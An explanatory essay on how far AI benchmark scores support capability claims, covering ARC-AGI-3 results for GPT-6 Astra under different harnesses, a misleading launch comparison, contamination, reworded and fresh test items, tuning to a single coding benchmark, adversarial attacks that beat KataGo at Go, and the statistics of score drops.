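When the benchmark was released, the best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports lower scores for two later models, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. On 24 July, Opus 5 scored 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), though ARC Prize had time to test it at only one effort setting.

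ARC Prize published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* on 3 September, the day OpenAI launched the model. The foundation had run the model on the semi-private games in two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and the model selects which notes to carry forward as it plays. The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long conversations so the model can keep using its earlier work.

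| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

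Astra's score depended far more on the harness than on the reasoning effort setting. Its best score was 62.7% in the shared harness and 99.9% in OpenAI's. With reasoning effort set to "none", it still scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness, 34 points higher than at maximum effort in the shared one.

That row also gives a clue about the cause. A model with its reasoning turned off should have little hidden reasoning to preserve, yet the adapter raised its score from 35.2% to 96.7%. Better access to what had already happened in the game probably explains much of the gain. (It is odd that "none" beat "low" in the Standard harness, and ARC Prize leaves this unexplained.)

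The 99.9% is the best of six results that average 98.3%. Choosing the best result makes little difference here, but it would have made a large difference in the Standard harness, where the average is 44.7%.

Astra could have scored 62.7% by finishing every level with about 26% more moves than the human baseline, since the score squares the ratio of baseline moves to Astra's moves. It could also have played as efficiently as people on some levels and never finished others. The second explanation is more likely, because ARC Prize observes that leading models generally play within the human range once they have worked out a game's rules.

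On the cases that Astra solved with both harnesses, runs with the adapter were also about 3.66 times faster and used 49% fewer tokens. There were 167 such cases, each a game played at a particular effort setting, out of a possible 480 if ARC Prize ran all 80 public and semi-private games at all six settings. The comparison leaves out the cases that Astra solved only with the adapter, so the savings on harder games could be quite different.

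The score does not account for cost. Astra's best run cost about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. People often failed, so a human success cost more than $18 on average. Astra needed less experience than the people did, but it was probably still much more expensive.

### Which number describes Astra?

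ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing models because every company's model then plays under the same conditions. It also thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with an interface this simple.

The foundation had another reason to distrust special harnesses. Before launch, researchers at Duke University built one after studying a few of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, but in another game the model scored 0.0% with or without it. A harness like this may contain a good deal of its designers' insight into particular games, and Chollet objects to treating skill supplied that way as evidence of a system's intelligence.

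The objection is much weaker against OpenAI's adapter, which relies on documented features that any developer can use and raised the score across a whole set of games that its designers presumably hadn't seen. Chollet made a similar distinction after an earlier dispute about OpenAI's settings. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that he considered general settings fair if they were available to every customer, but ruled out harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, and thought it acceptable if they clearly report the settings and the cost.

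One could also argue that the adapter makes the comparison with people fairer, because the human testers could remember what had happened ten moves earlier without deciding in advance what to write down. That argument doesn't apply to a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let Astra write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra built separate programs for finding routes, fighting and predicting patrols. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

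*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) points out that the benchmark doesn't fix how the game is presented to a model. A harness can supply an image, a grid of symbols, a summary of the objects or a list of what changed since the last move. No harness is neutral, so even the Standard harness, which is the same for every model, may suit some models better than others.

The meaning of a score also depends on which games were used. *VISTA* (2026) tests a visual harness on the 25 public games. ARC Prize keeps public-set scores off its official leaderboard because a system's designers may have studied those games. It has also released a program that gets 100% on all of them by replaying human moves.

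The 62.7% figure is the right one to support a claim that Astra is better than a rival, provided that the rival's score comes from the same harness. The 99.9% figure is better evidence of what Astra can do, because it shows that the model reliably succeeds under conditions that customers can reproduce. A claim that cites 99.9% has to name the adapter, because a customer who builds a product without the adapter's features may get results closer to the lower figure. ARC Prize now plans to publish both figures.

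### A false comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol

The launch table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed Astra's score of 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model. Astra ran with the adapter and Sol with the Standard harness. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that it had changed two settings for Astra "to better match real-world performance", but others repeated the comparison without the footnote.

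TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrected the error and admitted that the site's own launch coverage had made it. In the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. This eightfold rise is still enormous, but the launch table made it look nearly thirteenfold.

OpenAI had reason to know that 7.8% understated Sol's ability. According to The Decoder, the company had claimed that Sol could beat Opus 5 on the benchmark with OpenAI's latest API and two additional settings. Opus 5's 30.2% depends on its harness too, since TNW reports that Nvidia built one in which the model cleared every level. So we don't know how far ahead Astra would be if every company used the best general settings for its own model, and the gap could be small.

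Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* made the opposite error by saying that Astra's 62.7% essentially tied with its predecessor, which would mean the harness accounted for the whole improvement. Sol scored 7.8% in the same harness, so the harness can't account for all of it.

### Fewer moves than which people?

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline is the median among people who completed the level, although ARC Prize's summary says that Astra beat "the median tested human". Suppose ten people try a level and four finish it, in 40, 50, 60 and 90 actions. Under the rule in the ARC-AGI-3 paper, the baseline is the third-best result, 60 actions, even though most of the ten people did not finish.

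Leaving out the people who failed usually makes the baseline harder to beat, so the loose wording undersells Astra. The incentives may have helped it, though. The testers earned $5 for each game they completed and nothing extra for saving moves, and after 20 minutes the organisers prompted them to stop. Pressing a key to see what happens is often quicker for a person than thinking it through. A model loses points for every extra move and none for thinking. The people may have used more experience than they needed, and a group paid to save moves could have set a lower baseline. (Comparisons with people raise wider questions about who takes part and under what conditions.)

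Even so, the result surprised ARC Prize, which designed the test. It had expected AI systems to need many more moves than people, even in games the systems solved, and it now says this is still true only of brute-force methods.

### Could practice on similar games explain it?

The benchmark counts the moves a model makes during the test, which roughly corresponds to $E$ in Chollet's formula. It can't measure $P$, the relevant knowledge the model had before the test. Astra's low move counts could therefore mean that it learns quickly or that it had already trained on many similar games. ARC Prize tries to keep $P$ low by hiding the test games and making them unlike the public ones, but it can't inspect a company's training data.

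While testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on the older ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, the foundation noticed that the model's reasoning used the correct colour for each number in the puzzles, although the prompt had mentioned neither the colours nor the benchmark. The model had evidently seen a lot of ARC data. The foundation suspects that companies, deliberately or not, have trained on so many puzzles of this type that their models need to adapt very little to solve new ones.

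Even a small model can score well on a test if it is trained for the test's format. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a 75-million-parameter model, tiny by current standards, that the company designed around coloured grids and trained only on ARC data. With two attempts per puzzle, it solved about 76% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation set. On ARC-AGI-2 it solved about 17%. The later puzzles are harder for everyone, but few people would take the 76% as a sign of general reasoning ability.

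The evidence that companies trained models specifically for ARC-AGI-3 is circumstantial. Scores stayed below 1% until companies had had time to train new models knowing the format. The Decoder pointed out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public and could have trained it on similar puzzles, though nothing shows that it did. It also cited Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, on which Opus 5 scored 43.4 and statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Fable 5. If Opus 5's gain on ARC-AGI-3 came from a general ability to learn new games, we would expect a clearer lead on Witness. OpenAI says the two settings it changed for Astra don't specifically target the benchmark, but that statement is about the harness and doesn't address what was in the training data.

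Some of the gain may also come from models getting better at reading grids. *DiG-bench* (2026) includes five games that imitate the logic of public ARC-AGI-3 games in short strings of text. People needed fewer steps than models on the originals, but not on these text versions. The imitations weren't exact, because some of the puzzles are inherently spatial, but the result suggests the grid format accounted for part of the gap between people and earlier models. ARC Prize disagrees that perception was the obstacle, citing a single game on which Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% with the Duke harness.

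Astra's notes are the best evidence that it was learning as it played. It invented a compact shorthand for each game. One note recorded the turn number, the player's position, which way the player faced and that it carried nothing. Another listed the controls to use, in order, to lengthen and shorten parts of a mechanism. A lookup table wouldn't produce such notes about a game it had never seen. But a player experienced in similar games would also take good notes, and practice on them might have taught a model which facts to record.

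Practice probably explains some of the rise but is unlikely to explain all of it, because the player must still discover rules in each private game. Researchers could estimate how much practice contributed by testing Astra on games that look and work differently, or on altered versions of the existing ones.

### Has general intelligence arrived?

Entrepreneur reported that after the launch, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". TNW wrote that OpenAI had also declared the AGI era, but Entrepreneur's contributor wrote that the company had stopped short of calling Astra AGI.

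ARC Prize called the result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. Mike Knoop, another of its founders, wrote that the evidence for calling it AGI was still lacking. This can look like changing the criteria for AGI once a model meets them. In the spring, the ARC-AGI-3 paper had cited models' limited ability to cope with new domains as a key reason they fell short of AGI, and six months later a model had nearly solved the test of that ability.

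The foundation reasonably says in its defence that it made clear at launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill people can learn, as efficiently as they do. ARC-AGI-3 tests only a small part of those skills. Its games are deterministic, change only when the player acts and have a fixed goal. Someone learning to run a restaurant has to deal with customers who don't wait and goals that conflict or change. Failing ARC-AGI-3 would be strong evidence that a system isn't AGI, but passing it would remove only one reason to doubt that it is.

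Critics also point to uneven performance. The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick has used the phrase "jagged AGI" for systems that are superhuman at some things and unreliable at others. OpenAI's own table shows that an eightfold gain in learning unfamiliar games came with almost no gain on version 4.1.1 of Artificial Analysis' broad index of benchmarks, where Astra scored 61.2 and Sol 60.9. OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, but EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) noted in late October that the company had reported no result for Astra on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks.

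With OpenAI's memory features, Astra finished nearly every level of 55 puzzle games without being told the rules, usually in fewer moves than the typical person who finished them. Six months earlier, almost no model could finish more than a small part of a game. Supporting the broader claim that Astra learns new skills as efficiently as people do would require similar results on tasks that aren't puzzle games.

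ARC-AGI-3 scores can rise by only another tenth of a point in the adapter, though they still have room to rise in the Standard harness. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, the benchmark was missing from the launch charts that Mowshowitz lists in thezvi. ARC Prize is considering how to test open-ended innovation and the ability of AI systems to improve themselves. Working out an unstated goal is one of the main things the games test, yet Mowshowitz found that the new Astra struggled to work out what its user wanted, even though it solved extremely hard problems. That weakness may matter to users sooner than innovation or self-improvement.

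## Changing the questions to see whether the skill holds

ARC-AGI-3 measures how well a system learns something new. Most capability claims are about a skill the system already seems to have, such as arithmetic or fixing code. Testers can check these claims with less effort by changing the questions and seeing whether the score drops. A model that can work out the price of 12 apples at 30 cents each should also be able to work out the price of 13 pears at 40 cents each.

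How much a steady score proves depends on how far the new questions are from the old ones.

| Check | What changes | What a steady score supports | What a fall leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded items | The words, names or numbers in the same problem | The model isn't reciting a stored answer | Whether the new wording is harder for everyone |
| Fresh items of the same kind | The whole question, written to the old recipe | The score didn't depend on having seen the questions | Whether the new questions are harder |
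| A different task | The format and the job, but supposedly not the skill | The skill isn't tied to one format | Whether the two tasks really need the same skill |
| A search for failures | Whatever the searcher thinks will break the system | This much effort found nothing | How often ordinary users will meet the failure |

The last row doesn't quite belong on a scale of distance, because someone looking for failures may find one very close to the original test. In Go, researchers found one without changing the rules.

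### New names and numbers

GSM8K, which OpenAI released in 2021, is a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems with public answers. By 2024 leading models got more than 90% of its test questions right. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 of the problems into templates with replaceable names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. GPT-4o scored about 95% on the new versions, almost the same as on the originals. Several smaller models lost a few points, and changing the numbers lowered their scores more than changing the names.

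Accuracy fell much more when the researchers added a sentence that looked relevant but wasn't. In one problem, a man picks kiwis over three days, and five of them are a bit smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five from the total. On problems like this, accuracy fell by about 65% for the worst-affected model and about 17% for o1-preview, then OpenAI's best reasoning model.

These models are old, and later ones do better on the same material. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) starts from the same 100 problems. GPT-4o-mini was the only model tested whose accuracy collapsed when irrelevant material surrounded the problem, and the stronger models mostly handled new wording and formatting. The prompts differed from those in the earlier studies, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

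*Fragile Thoughts* (2026) alters a partly worked solution but not the question. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still got about 98% right when steps were missing from the solution. Tools don't necessarily help with altered questions. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), a method in which the model writes a program and runs it was the least robust to changed names and numbers. If the model misreads the problem, the program will still carry out the wrong calculation.

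Harder problems still separate recent models. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 changes to the text of problems from the AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong high-school students. GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Two small open models, Nemotron-7B and a version of Qwen3, lost 53% and 47%. The paper concludes that open models have adapted too closely to the usual layout of a problem.

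Claude Opus 4.6 doesn't fit that explanation. It was one of the leading closed models of its time, yet it lost 52%. A model that strong probably doesn't need standard formatting to do contest mathematics. It might have refused the strange-looking text, run out of its token allowance, or answered in a form that the marking software couldn't read. Someone would have to look at the wrong answers to find out, and until then the 52% loss is weak evidence about its mathematical ability.

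A model can keep its score on reworded questions without being able to solve a new kind of problem. All 50 versions of a GSM-Symbolic template have the same solution steps, so a model could pass by learning the steps for each of the 100 templates.

### Fresh questions from the same recipe

Writing new questions avoids this. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI had people write GSM1k, a private set of more than 1,000 problems in the style of GSM8K, without help from a language model. The worst-affected models scored about 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and in some model families, including Mistral and Phi, nearly every version scored lower. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop.

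The researchers also checked how likely each model was to reproduce GSM8K's questions word for word. Scores tended to fall further for models that were more likely to do so, which suggests that contamination explains part of the gap. The relationship was loose, so contamination doesn't explain all of it. Even the models whose scores fell most could solve many problems they had never seen, so they had real skill, though less than their old scores implied.

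The hard part is making new questions that are no harder than the old ones. Recht and colleagues faced this problem in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and for years researchers had compared image-recognition programs on the same test set. The team collected 10,000 new photographs from the same website, Flickr, following the original procedure as closely as they could. When they tested dozens of existing programs on the new photographs, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points.

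The ranking of the programs hardly changed on the new photographs, and each point that a program had gained on the old test set corresponded to slightly more than a point on the new one. This is evidence against the suspicion that researchers had tuned their programs to the old set for years, because the newest programs would have benefited most from that tuning and should have lost the most. The old scores overstated accuracy on the new photographs, but they were still a good guide to which program was better.

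Much of the fall came from how the researchers chose the photographs. They had shown each candidate to several paid workers and recorded how many agreed that it fitted the label. When they picked the photographs with the most agreement, the programs did about as well as on the original set. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom et al., 2020) later found that matching the two sets on agreement rate had made the new one harder, because some photographs get a high rate by luck when only a few workers judge each one. The paper estimated that correcting for this would shrink an 11.7-point fall to about 3.6 points.

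So the same programs could appear to lose 12 points, 4 points or nothing, depending on which photographs counted as "of the same kind". Anyone who reports a drop in scores on new questions therefore needs separate evidence that those questions are as hard as the originals.

### Same code, different job

Many claims are about skills as broad as programming. New questions that closely match the original test are too similar to it to check these claims, because a model that is good at programming should be able to do more than one kind of programming task.

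Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, tested this in August on models that developers had tuned for one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. It has 500 tasks from 12 Python projects. In each, the model gets a real bug report or feature request and a copy of the project's code, and must produce a change that passes the project's tests. Django, a toolkit for building websites, supplies 46% of the tasks.

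The researchers built three other tests from Django's code, each with 359 items. In *generation*, the model writes the body of a function from a description. In *completion*, it gets the first half of a function and writes the rest. In *repair*, it gets a file with one broken function and the resulting error report, and has to find and fix the function. They also added 341 recent puzzles from LiveCodeBench, a set of short, self-contained programming problems.

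They then compared seven publicly released models with the base models that developers had built them from. The table shows the change in percentage points.

| Tuned model | SWE-bench | Generation | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
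| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

Every model gained at least 13 points on SWE-bench. On the other four tests, 18 of the 28 results were worse than the base model's and ten were better, by at most 4.7 points.

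These results are stronger evidence of missing transfer than of damage. With 359 items and one attempt each, a change of less than about seven points could easily be due to chance. Most of the larger drops were in the scores of OpenHands LM and the small SWE-agent model, and Shibaev and colleagues report that these two sometimes failed to follow the instructions. The other five models' scores mostly changed little. Six of the seven models gained slightly on generation, which may reflect a little real transfer, but these gains are tiny compared with a gain of 30 points on SWE-bench.

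The researchers also tuned two of the base models themselves, separately on each of the three Django tasks. All six tuned models improved on the task they had practised, by 5 to 23 points. Of the 18 results on tasks they hadn't practised, five were better and 13 were worse.

One could object that the Django tests were unfair to the public models. Their developers had trained them to work as agents that search through a project and run commands, and the tests allowed neither. Perhaps the models had learned to navigate a large project, a useful skill that the tests couldn't show. If so, "improves at resolving reported issues with these tools" would still be a fair claim, but "improves at coding" wouldn't.

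The study covers one project and fairly small models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Shibaev and colleagues accept that leading models have improved at many coding tasks at once, and that a large gap on a benchmark usually means a real difference in ability. Their warning applies mainly to models with similar scores. Even among base models, Qwen3-32B beat Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on SWE-bench by 23% to 7% but lost on completion by 43.5% to 60.2%. A firm choosing between the two by their SWE-bench scores would have picked the worse one for finishing programmers' half-written functions.

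### A trick that beats the best Go programs

The checks so far use questions that people wrote or collected without trying to make a particular system fail. Kelly and colleagues, however, built Humanity's First Exam from easy questions that at least one model had got wrong. Researchers studying the game of Go went further and trained a program to find failures.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it. KataGo, a Go program, plays far better than any human. Before each move it examines possible continuations, and the number it examines, called *visits*, is a rough measure of how much computation it uses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat KataGo. It learned from games against a fixed copy of KataGo and could look up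 what KataGo's neural network would do in any position.

The first adversary won by tricking KataGo into ending the game early, which worked only when KataGo hardly searched ahead. The researchers blocked this with a simple rule, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 of its games. They repeated the training against the protected version, and the resulting adversary used a different trick: it lets KataGo build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

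At 4,096 visits, where KataGo is much stronger than the best people, the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games. It still won 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, which would take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Yet amateurs easily beat the adversary.

People can use the trick too. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned it from the adversary's games and won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since beaten several other leading Go programs in the same way.

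KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after more training it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested this repair and two others by training new attacks against each.

| Repair | New attack | KataGo's visits, or its replacement's | Attacker's wins |
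|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, to December 2023 | A new trick without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| The same | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| More practice, to May 2024 | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | The last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same | A newly trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| The same | The same new attack | 4,096 | 4% |
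| A different type of neural network | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

Attacks still beat every repaired program, but the repairs made attacking harder. The new attack trained against the program that had gone through nine rounds almost stopped working once the program searched further. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack required few resources, but the defended programs kept losing to slightly different rings.

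### Missing competence or a rare gap?

KataGo's defenders can say that this is a rare gap. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019 without anyone exploiting the weakness, as far as Wang and colleagues know. Let $q$ be the share of games in which a dangerous ring appears, $f$ the chance that the program then loses, and $g$ its chance of losing any other game. Then

$$P(\text{loss}) = q f + (1-q)\,g$$

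If rings appeared in one game in 10,000 and KataGo lost 97% of those games, the weakness would cause about one extra loss in 10,000 games. An opponent who knows the trick can bring about a ring in nearly every game, which moves $q$ close to 1 without changing the program.

But the question is about KataGo, and $q$ describes its opponents. The failed repairs suggest that KataGo lacks an ability. If it had merely seen too few rings, practice on rings should have fixed the problem. In the nine-round repair, 18% of the practice games were against the current attacker, and KataGo still misjudged rings that looked slightly different. To people these differences are minor, and an experienced player can teach a beginner to defend against all of these rings. KataGo seems to have learned many particular shapes without learning the general idea of when a ring of stones is safe.

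That ability is small and rarely needed, so KataGo can lack it and still get superhuman results against people who play normally. The claim "KataGo beats professionals in ordinary games" is still true, but "No human can beat KataGo" is false. So is "KataGo understands everything a good amateur understands about Go", which many people would have inferred from its results. A developer who relied on the same kind of program to detect fraud would have to plan for the worst case, because fraudsters look for similar weaknesses and share the ones they find.

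Finding no failures proves little unless the search was serious. Years of normal play against the Go program KataGo exposed no failures, but an adversary trained to beat it found some, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

### When an index changes its tests

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis, the testing firm, replaced much of its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several benchmarks. The change was a rough natural experiment, because any models that owed their scores to public questions in their training data should have fallen when the questions became private.

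Some scores fell on the new version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model (anyone can download its parameters), scored 45 on the old version in September, according to a Xiaomi comparison reported in SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026). It scored 32 on the new one, version 5. Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model, scored 58 on both. Private questions or hidden answers now account for 60% of the index, according to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The gap between the leader and the best open model widened from 3 points to 12.

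IT之家 concluded that the new index had removed the gains developers made by practising on public questions. That may be partly true, but the individual results fit that explanation poorly. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* marks both tests that the report singles out for especially wide gaps as not private. On HLE-Diamond, a revised set of the expert-level questions in Humanity's Last Exam, Opus 5.5 scored 68% and the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37%. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of research tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 63% and Kimi scored 34%.

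Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* labels the coding test FrontierCode 2.0 as private. The open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28% on it, ahead of Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon at 25.7%, though Opus 5.5, also closed, beat them both. If keeping tests private were what hurt open models, one would expect Gemini to score higher than DeepSeek.

The results count against the idea that private questions alone revealed the open models' weaknesses, but they don't rule out tuning for the old tests. Developers who had tuned their models for last year's benchmarks would lose that advantage on any new test, even one with public questions.

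Harder questions could widen the gap without any tuning. In a common model of test results, the chance of a right answer depends on the difference between the system's ability $\theta$ and the question's difficulty $b$:

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

Two systems with abilities of 3 and 2 would score 95% and 88% on easy questions ($b=0$), a gap of 7 points. On hard questions ($b=2.5$), the same systems would score 62% and 38%, a gap of 24 points. The old index already showed a similar pattern. In April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put the best open models 6 points behind GPT-5.5 overall. On CritPt, a test of research-level physics, the three leading open models scored 4% to 12%, while GPT-5.5 scored 27%.

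The mix of subjects changed as well. Artificial Analysis counted two new benchmarks and three upgraded ones among the nine in version 5. A test of long office projects is one of the benchmarks with the largest weight, 15% each. A model that is relatively weak at such projects would lose points even if it had never seen a test question in training.

The steady 58 for Opus 5.5 is also less informative than it looks. Artificial Analysis chose the upper and lower limits of the formula that feeds the office test results into the index, and different limits would have produced a different total for the same work. The firm says it may update the reference values as models improve, and scores from different versions of the index can't be compared directly.

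The 12-point gap depends on which models and settings one compares. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 points, but its parameters weren't yet public when the index came out, and the best model that people could download scored 32. Opus 5.5's score varied by 23 points between its low and maximum effort settings, which cost $0.98 and $10.04 per task.

Private questions make copying harder, but developers can still train models on the format. Artificial Analysis, for example, publishes sample tasks for its private office test. To find out how much public questions raised any of these models' scores, testers would have to give that model both old public questions and new private ones of the same kind and difficulty, as the GSM1k researchers did.

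### Could the fall be chance?

Suppose a model gets 180 of 200 original questions right (90%) and 160 of 200 new ones (80%). The best estimate of the fall is 10 points, but another 200 questions of each kind would give a somewhat different result. The standard error of the difference between two independent proportions is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{200} + \frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{200}} \approx 0.035$$

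A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 7 points, in each direction, so the true fall is plausibly anywhere from 3 to 17 points. The model's score probably did fall, but the loss could be small or nearly a fifth of the score.

With 30 questions in each set, as in one year of the AIME, the same two percentages would give an interval from an 8-point rise to a 28-point fall. With 1,000 questions in each set, the interval would be a fall of about 7 to 13 points.

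Reworded questions allow a sharper comparison because each one has a partner. Suppose the model gets 24 questions right in their original form and wrong in their altered form, and four the other way round. The fall is still 20 questions out of 200, or 10 points, but its standard error is now

$$\frac{\sqrt{24 + 4 - 20^2/200}}{200} \approx 0.025$$

and the interval narrows to between 5 and 15 points. A report that gives only the two averages throws this information away. (If testers generate many versions of each question, they should treat the versions as a group, since 50 variations on one template are much less informative than 50 separate problems.)

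### Give people the altered test too

A fall can be statistically solid and still say nothing unusual about the model, because the new questions may be harder for everybody. The simplest way to find out is to give both sets to people and subtract their fall from the model's:

$$\text{excess fall} = (M_{\text{old}} - M_{\text{new}}) - (H_{\text{old}} - H_{\text{new}})$$

$M$ is the model's score and $H$ is the people's score. If people drop from 85% to 77% while the model drops from 90% to 80%, the model's excess drop is only 2 points. If people score 85% on both versions, the model's whole 10-point drop needs an explanation other than harder questions. The human scores are also uncertain, so with one human answer per question, the 2-point excess would have an interval of roughly −8 to 12 points. Several people should answer each question, and nobody should see both versions of it, because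 they would remember the first.

In the GSM1k study, people given 15 minutes solved about four problems from either set, so the new problems were probably not much harder. For *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar and colleagues (2020) trained five people to label photographs from the old and new sets, and accepted more than one label where a photograph showed several things. The people did about equally well on both sets, while the programs still did worse on the new one. The programs therefore probably had a real weakness, though unequal difficulty had exaggerated it. In Go, the comparison with people was also useful because amateurs could beat the adversary that beat KataGo. If they had lost to it, its wins over KataGo would have looked like ordinary good play.

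Comparing a model's results with people's matters most when a question is changed in order to confuse. Teachers put details like the five small kiwis in the kiwi problem into word problems because some children subtract them. A model that also subtracts them seems not to understand what it is counting, but the mistake doesn't distinguish it from those children.

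## Checking that the score predicts performance outside the test

A model can keep its score on reworded and newly written questions and still lack the ability the test is named after. For example, a "common sense" test might mostly measure how well a model predicts which sentences usually follow one another in English, and new questions of the same kind would measure that too. To check whether the score reflects the named ability, testers have to compare it with performance outside the test.

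*Construct validity* is the degree to which a score is evidence for the ability the test is named after. *Predictive validity* is the degree to which a score predicts a separate outcome that matters. An employer's typing test has high construct validity because it measures typing, but it may not predict who will make a good editor. Conversely, a "reasoning" test that mostly measures how well a model reads long texts is badly named, but it may still predict which model will write the best summaries of company reports.

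### What benchmark builders leave out

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, checked how well researchers justify inferring an ability from a benchmark score. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model cut them to 522. Twenty-nine experts then selected 445 papers that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark, and answered 21 questions about each.

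The reviewers separated the ability a benchmark is supposed to measure from its task and scoring rule. For GSM8K, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the rule is that the answer must match exactly. A claim about reasoning relies on all three being consistent with one another.

| What the reviewers looked for | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
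|---|---|
| A definition of the ability | 78.2% |
| Complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Random sampling of at least some questions | 17.1% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results | 16.0% |
| Any evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| A comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |

Nearly half of the definitions were of abilities whose meaning is contested, such as "harmlessness". The comparison in the last row comes closest to predictive validity, and more than two thirds of the benchmarks did not include one.

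Poor sampling can make a score misleading even when every question is sound. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, an American mathematics contest. Students take it without calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with, and a model's score doesn't show how well it would handle larger ones.

Several of their recommendations apply to anyone making a capability claim. Benchmark builders should define the ability they are testing, state what the definition leaves out, and measure the ability's parts separately. They should also check whether the lack of an unrelated skill is lowering the score. About a fifth of the benchmarks require answers in a special format, so a model could get the chemistry right and still lose marks for a misplaced bracket. Testing the format separately would show how often this happens.

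The percentages are approximate. When two people reviewed the same 46 papers, their average agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A benchmark published without evidence of validity may still be valid, but readers can't tell from the paper.

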